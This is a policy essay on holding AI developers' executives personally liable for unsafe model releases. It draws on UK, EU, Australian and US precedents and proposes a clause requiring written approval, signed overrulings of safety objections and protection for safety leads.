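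Lawyers use the term *non-delegable duty* for something stricter. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a council could be liable for a pupil's injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, however carefully it had chosen the contractor. That rule is reasonable for an institution with insurance, but it would punish an AI executive for a tester's mistake she had no way of spotting. The Australian version is therefore a better model for personal liability.

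The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also keeps a duty with a company's leaders. Management bodies must approve and oversee their company's security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable. But the duty falls on the whole board, so each director can claim to have relied on the others. A law on AI releases would work better if it required one person to make the decision.

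That person also needs real power. Under the Australian laws, a person's duty extends as far as their capacity to "influence and control the matter". This includes any control they would have had without an arrangement meant to remove it, so a chief executive can't escape the duty by signing his powers over to a new head of safety. At an AI developer, the most important powers are approving a release, setting its date and budget, and deciding how many people work on safety. Budget approvals and bonus letters are probably better evidence of who holds these powers than an organisation chart. But a founder who expresses his wishes only in conversation may leave no evidence.

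### Putting the overruling in writing

British government departments have a good procedure for recording who overruled a warning. The top civil servant in a department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the civil servant considers improper or poor value, the civil servant can ask for a written *ministerial direction*. The minister can still go ahead, but has to sign the direction and take over responsibility for the spending. In June 2015 the top civil servant in the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to a charity called Kids Company. Two ministers directed him in writing to pay it, so when the charity closed that August, the record already showed who had made the decision.

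An AI developer could use the same procedure when a safety lead objects to a release. The executive, not just a subordinate, would then have to sign the most specific document in the file. The procedure could fail if the safety lead objects to everything to protect herself, or never objects because her boss has asked her not to put objections in writing.

American prosecutors now have a reason to look for such records. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Robinson explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026) that prosecutors are to check whether a company's records reliably show the human decisions and warnings around its AI, and who was responsible for oversight. The guidance creates no new duty to keep records, but a company with poor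 ones would find it harder to persuade prosecutors that its programme worked.

Civil servants can ask for a direction partly because ministers can't easily sack them. A safety lead needs similar security, and EU law already has several versions of it. A large bank can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. An employer can't dismiss a data protection officer for doing the job. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act. Under that directive, if a worker is treated badly after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

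These protections have gaps. The whistleblower rules cover reports of infringements, so they don't cover objections to a launch that is unwise but lawful. A company can also keep its safety lead on the payroll but stop inviting her to meetings. Some safety leads will be bad at their jobs, so making them impossible to dismiss would go too far, and it is better for the law to protect their objections than their positions.

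### Keeping the penalty personal

If a company reimburses an executive for a fine, the fine loses most of its deterrent effect. In 2020 New South Wales made it an offence to insure or indemnify anyone against fines under its workplace safety law. A similar rule for AI should still let companies pay for an executive's lawyer, at least until a court finds against the executive, because otherwise innocent people might settle to save money. A company could get around the ban by paying the executive a larger bonus the following year, so the regulator would need to see later pay decisions.

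Recovering pay an executive has already earned, often called a *clawback*, targets the incentive more precisely. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover bonuses that executives received based on accounts the company later corrected, even if the executives did nothing wrong. British banks must be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. In the best-known case, Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. But the board was under intense public pressure, and few boards act this firmly without it.

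From 2023 the Department of Justice ran a trial programme that cut a company's fine by the amount the company recovered from culpable employees. The department called the programme a success and reported that 16 companies had agreed to build compliance criteria into their pay systems, but those agreements don't show that anyone behaved better.

When a company corrects its accounts, the correction gives a clear reason to claw back a bonus and shows exactly how much to recover. AI has no equivalent, so a regulator would first have to find that someone approved a release improperly. An executive with a EUR 200,000 bonus for launching on time would then lose the reward for rushing, but a founder whose wealth is in shares he already owns would lose almost nothing.

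### The burden of proof that Britain dropped

Britain came close to a much tougher rule for bankers. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) traces it to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose June 2013 report recommended reversing the burden of proof. Parliament did so in the Banking Reform Act that year. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could prove she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Proposals announced to change the Senior Managers and Certification Regimes* calls this the "presumption of responsibility".

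The rule was due to start on 7 March 2016 with the rest of the regime, but in October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would abandon it. Kingsley Napley (2015) quotes the Treasury's plan to amend the commencement order so that the rule wouldn't take effect in March. Parliament repealed the rule in 2016, and regulators have had to prove their case ever since.

Its defenders argued that banks were too opaque for outsiders to find out who was at fault. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate* (2015), a peer calls banks "impenetrable" and quotes the economist John Kay: "You take the bonus, you take the rap". On this view, it is fair to ask a manager who accepts high pay for running a business to show how she ran it.

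Opponents of the reversed burden of proof were more concerned about the principle than about bankers. The Bishop of Southwark warned of a "grave precedent" that could spread to people accused of pollution or negligence, according to Church in Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015). Others raised practical objections. The government was about to extend the regime to thousands of small firms, and supporters of dropping the reversed burden told the Commons that it would be disproportionate for those firms and unfair if it applied only to banks (Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate* (2016)). A headhunter quoted in City A.M.'s *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears* said the original plan would have put people off joining boards.

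Nobody can know how much the change mattered, because the reverse burden of proof never operated. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, told MPs that dropping it didn't dilute the regime (Central Banking's *BoE's Bailey defends dropping reverse burden of proof*). Simon Morris, a lawyer quoted in CMS Law-Now's *Senior managers and certification regime extension to all FS sectors* (2015), called the change an astonishing U-turn but thought the reversal would never have made much difference in practice. There have since been few cases over failures to manage other people's work, which gives some reason to doubt both men.

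The presumption of innocence allows some reversals of the burden of proof. It protects people facing criminal charges, and cases that could lead to heavy regulatory fines can count as criminal. But the European Court of Human Rights has accepted legal presumptions within reasonable limits since a 1988 case against France. British safety law makes an employer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to protect people. The Court of Appeal upheld that rule in 2002, partly because the offence carried only a fine. A reversal would be much harder to defend if the executive could go to prison.

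The argument about opaque companies is at least as strong for AI as it was for banks. But AI has so little established practice that an executive would struggle to prove her steps were reasonable. A lighter rule would require her only to produce some evidence of the steps she took. The regulator would then have to prove that they weren't reasonable.

### Whom to pursue first

After a harmful release, the authorities depend on the company for most of the evidence. The order in which they pursue the company and its executives partly determines whether the company looks for that evidence and whom it blames.

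A law could have authorities penalize the company first and punish individuals only for a knowing breach. This approach is simple and makes scapegoats less useful, since the company pays the fine no matter who was at fault. But it gives the company little reason to investigate. A memo proving that an executive knew about the danger would expose her to punishment and probably raise the company's fine, so its lawyers might prefer to present the failure as an honest misjudgment by many people.

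If the authorities pursue the company and the individuals together, they can offer the company a lower fine in exchange for evidence against the individuals. Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, set out the strictest version of this approach as US Deputy Attorney General. The company had to identify everyone involved in the misconduct, "regardless of their position, status or seniority", and got no credit for cooperating if it declined to find out who they were. Prosecutors were to focus on individuals from the start, partly so that junior employees would give evidence against their superiors. A settlement with the company would not normally protect anyone who worked there, and prosecutors who decided against charging an individual had to record why.

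Yates also anticipated that companies would understate some people's roles, so prosecutors were to compare the company's account with their own investigation to check that it hadn't done so. This protects well against scapegoating if prosecutors have the staff to do it. The risk of personal sanctions also makes employees hire their own lawyers and stop talking, which can slow the internal investigation everyone relies on. In 2018 the department relaxed the rule to cover only people "substantially involved", because gathering facts about minor participants was delaying cases. It restored the full requirement in 2021.

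The policy in force since March 2026 comes closer to putting individuals first. It covers all federal corporate crime except some competition cases. A company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem will normally avoid prosecution, though it must give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims. The Department of Justice says this lets prosecutors "quickly pursue culpable individuals". Full cooperation still includes disclosing the facts about everyone involved, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

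For a company that would otherwise face a $400 million fine, the policy makes self-investigation very valuable:

| What the company does | Likely fine |
|---|---|
| Reports itself in time, cooperates and fixes the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | None |
| Does the same, but its report doesn't count as voluntary, or the offence is too serious to waive | $100 million to $200 million |
| Cooperates only after prosecutors start investigating | $200 million or more |

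A company can therefore save hundreds of millions of dollars by handing over names, which gives it a strong incentive to name the wrong people. Under the November 2024 version of the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, "involvement by executive management" counted as an aggravating circumstance, so a company could lose its presumption of leniency by naming its chief executive but not by naming an engineer. The 2026 list of aggravating circumstances that Debevoise quotes doesn't mention executives, but it still includes how pervasive the misconduct was, so a company may still pay less if it blames a few junior people.

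Developers also have to report to the right authority. Debevoise notes that disclosure only to a state government generally doesn't qualify, so a developer that reported an incident to California but not to federal prosecutors could miss the discount.

An AI regulator could reward a company for identifying a culprit only after it had handed over the documents showing who set the launch date, who controlled the safety budget and who received each warning. This would keep the incentive to cooperate but reduce the temptation to name a scapegoat. The regulator could then pursue the company and its executives at the same time, without relying on the company's choice of suspects.

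### A clause for release decisions

A legislator could combine these choices in a clause like this one, which would apply to models with systemic risk:

1. A provider may not release a model, or put it to work inside the company, until one named executive with the actual power to stop this has approved it in writing.
2. The approving executive must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company has finished the tests in its safety framework and brought the risk within the framework's limits. The executive may delegate the work but not this duty.
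3. Anyone who directs the approval, or who sets the launch date, the safety budget or the size of the safety team, owes the same duty to the extent of that power, whatever their title.
4. The safety lead may object in writing. Anyone who overrules the objection must sign their reasons, and the company must send both documents to the regulator before the release.
5. The safety lead isn't liable for a release she couldn't stop if she reported honestly what she knew. If the company dismisses, demotes or sidelines her within two years of an objection, it must prove that it had another reason.
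6. The regulator must prove a breach. If the approval or the reasons for overruling an objection are missing from the company's records, the executives concerned must first produce some evidence of the steps they took.
7. The company may not reimburse a personal penalty. It must hold back any bonus tied to the release for three years, and cancel it if the regulator proves a breach by the person who earned it.

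A breach would lead to a fine or a ban on approving releases, whether or not the model harmed anyone. Only lying to the regulator or hiding an objection could lead to prison. A small regulator could concentrate on contested releases, since only those produce documents under paragraph 4. The weak point is still the safety framework, whose limits the regulator would have to review.

### Two releases under the clause

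In the first case, a developer's framework bars the release of any model that succeeds at more than 2 of 50 tasks in its power-grid test. One model succeeds at 6, and the safety lead objects in writing. The chief executive, who holds the approval power, overrules her because a rival is launching on Thursday. He writes that new monitoring will catch any misuse. Overruling her isn't itself a breach, and he would have a good defence if outside testers had found that 5 of the 6 successes were grading errors. But if nobody had tested the monitoring, the regulator could show that he had no reasonable basis for thinking the risk was within the limit.

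A shrewder chief executive would have the head of product sign instead. She would be liable if she could have refused, and paragraph 3 would cover him too, because he directed her approval. If he gave the order in person, the case against him would depend on her testimony, and she would have a reason to exaggerate his role.

In the second case, the company's chart names the safety lead as the "owner" of cyber risk, but she can't delay anything. She asks for six testers and three weeks. The chief executive gives her two testers and four days. She writes in her report that the team completed only a third of the tests, but she doesn't object formally because nobody has ever acted on an objection. The head of product approves the release without reading the report. Under a law that punished whoever was named as the risk owner, the safety lead would be the obvious defendant.

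| Person | Chief executive overrules the safety lead | Safety lead never had the power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Liable, unless he had good grounds to think the risk was within the limit | Liable if he knew, or should have known, that the staff and time were inadequate |
| Head of product | Not liable, unless she approved the release for him | Liable, because she approved it without reading the report |
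| Safety lead | Not liable | Not liable, because her report was honest |
| Company | Corporate fine for inadequate risk management | Corporate fine for inadequate risk management |

Her request for six testers is the most important document in the second case, because without it the chief executive could claim that nobody had told him two testers weren't enough. Paragraph 5 arguably lets a safety lead stay silent while a dangerous model is released. Requiring her to object would fix that, but it would also create an offence for the person with the least power. Requiring an honest report seems the better compromise, provided that someone with power has a duty to read it.

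### What the EU, its members and the Code could add

The EU could put the whole clause, apart from the prison terms, into an amended AI Act. Its market abuse rules already require member states to let their authorities fine individuals for insider dealing, with a maximum fine of at least EUR 5 million, and temporarily ban managers from their posts. But the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so legislators would have to either let it punish individual managers, which would be unusual, or bring in national authorities.

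The EU can't create a prison sentence by regulation. Under Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can adopt a directive with minimum rules on crimes and penalties if this is essential for enforcing a policy it has already harmonised. Each participating member state then writes the offence into its own law. The EU adopted such a directive for environmental crime in 2024. The prosecution would bear the burden of proof, as a 2016 EU directive requires in criminal cases, with only limited room for presumptions.

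Member states can already use their general laws on negligent homicide, false statements and director disqualification against AI executives. They have less freedom to write special rules for AI developers. The AI Act is meant to stop states from adding their own restrictions on developing and selling AI unless the Act allows them, so a state that fined a manager merely for her company's breach of Article 55 would probably face a legal challenge. An offence of knowingly or negligently endangering life that applied to every industry would be less open to challenge. The offences that Italy's parliament has told its government to create fall between these two cases, because they are specific to AI but require a concrete danger.

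The Code of Practice can't impose personal sanctions, but a revised Code could include commitments to name one approving executive for each release, record every overruled objection, protect the safety lead and hold back launch bonuses. Signatories would write these commitments into employment contracts as far as national labour law allows, but the employer would still decide whether to enforce them. A developer could adopt all of this without waiting for a new Code, though its chief executive would have to agree to limit their own power.
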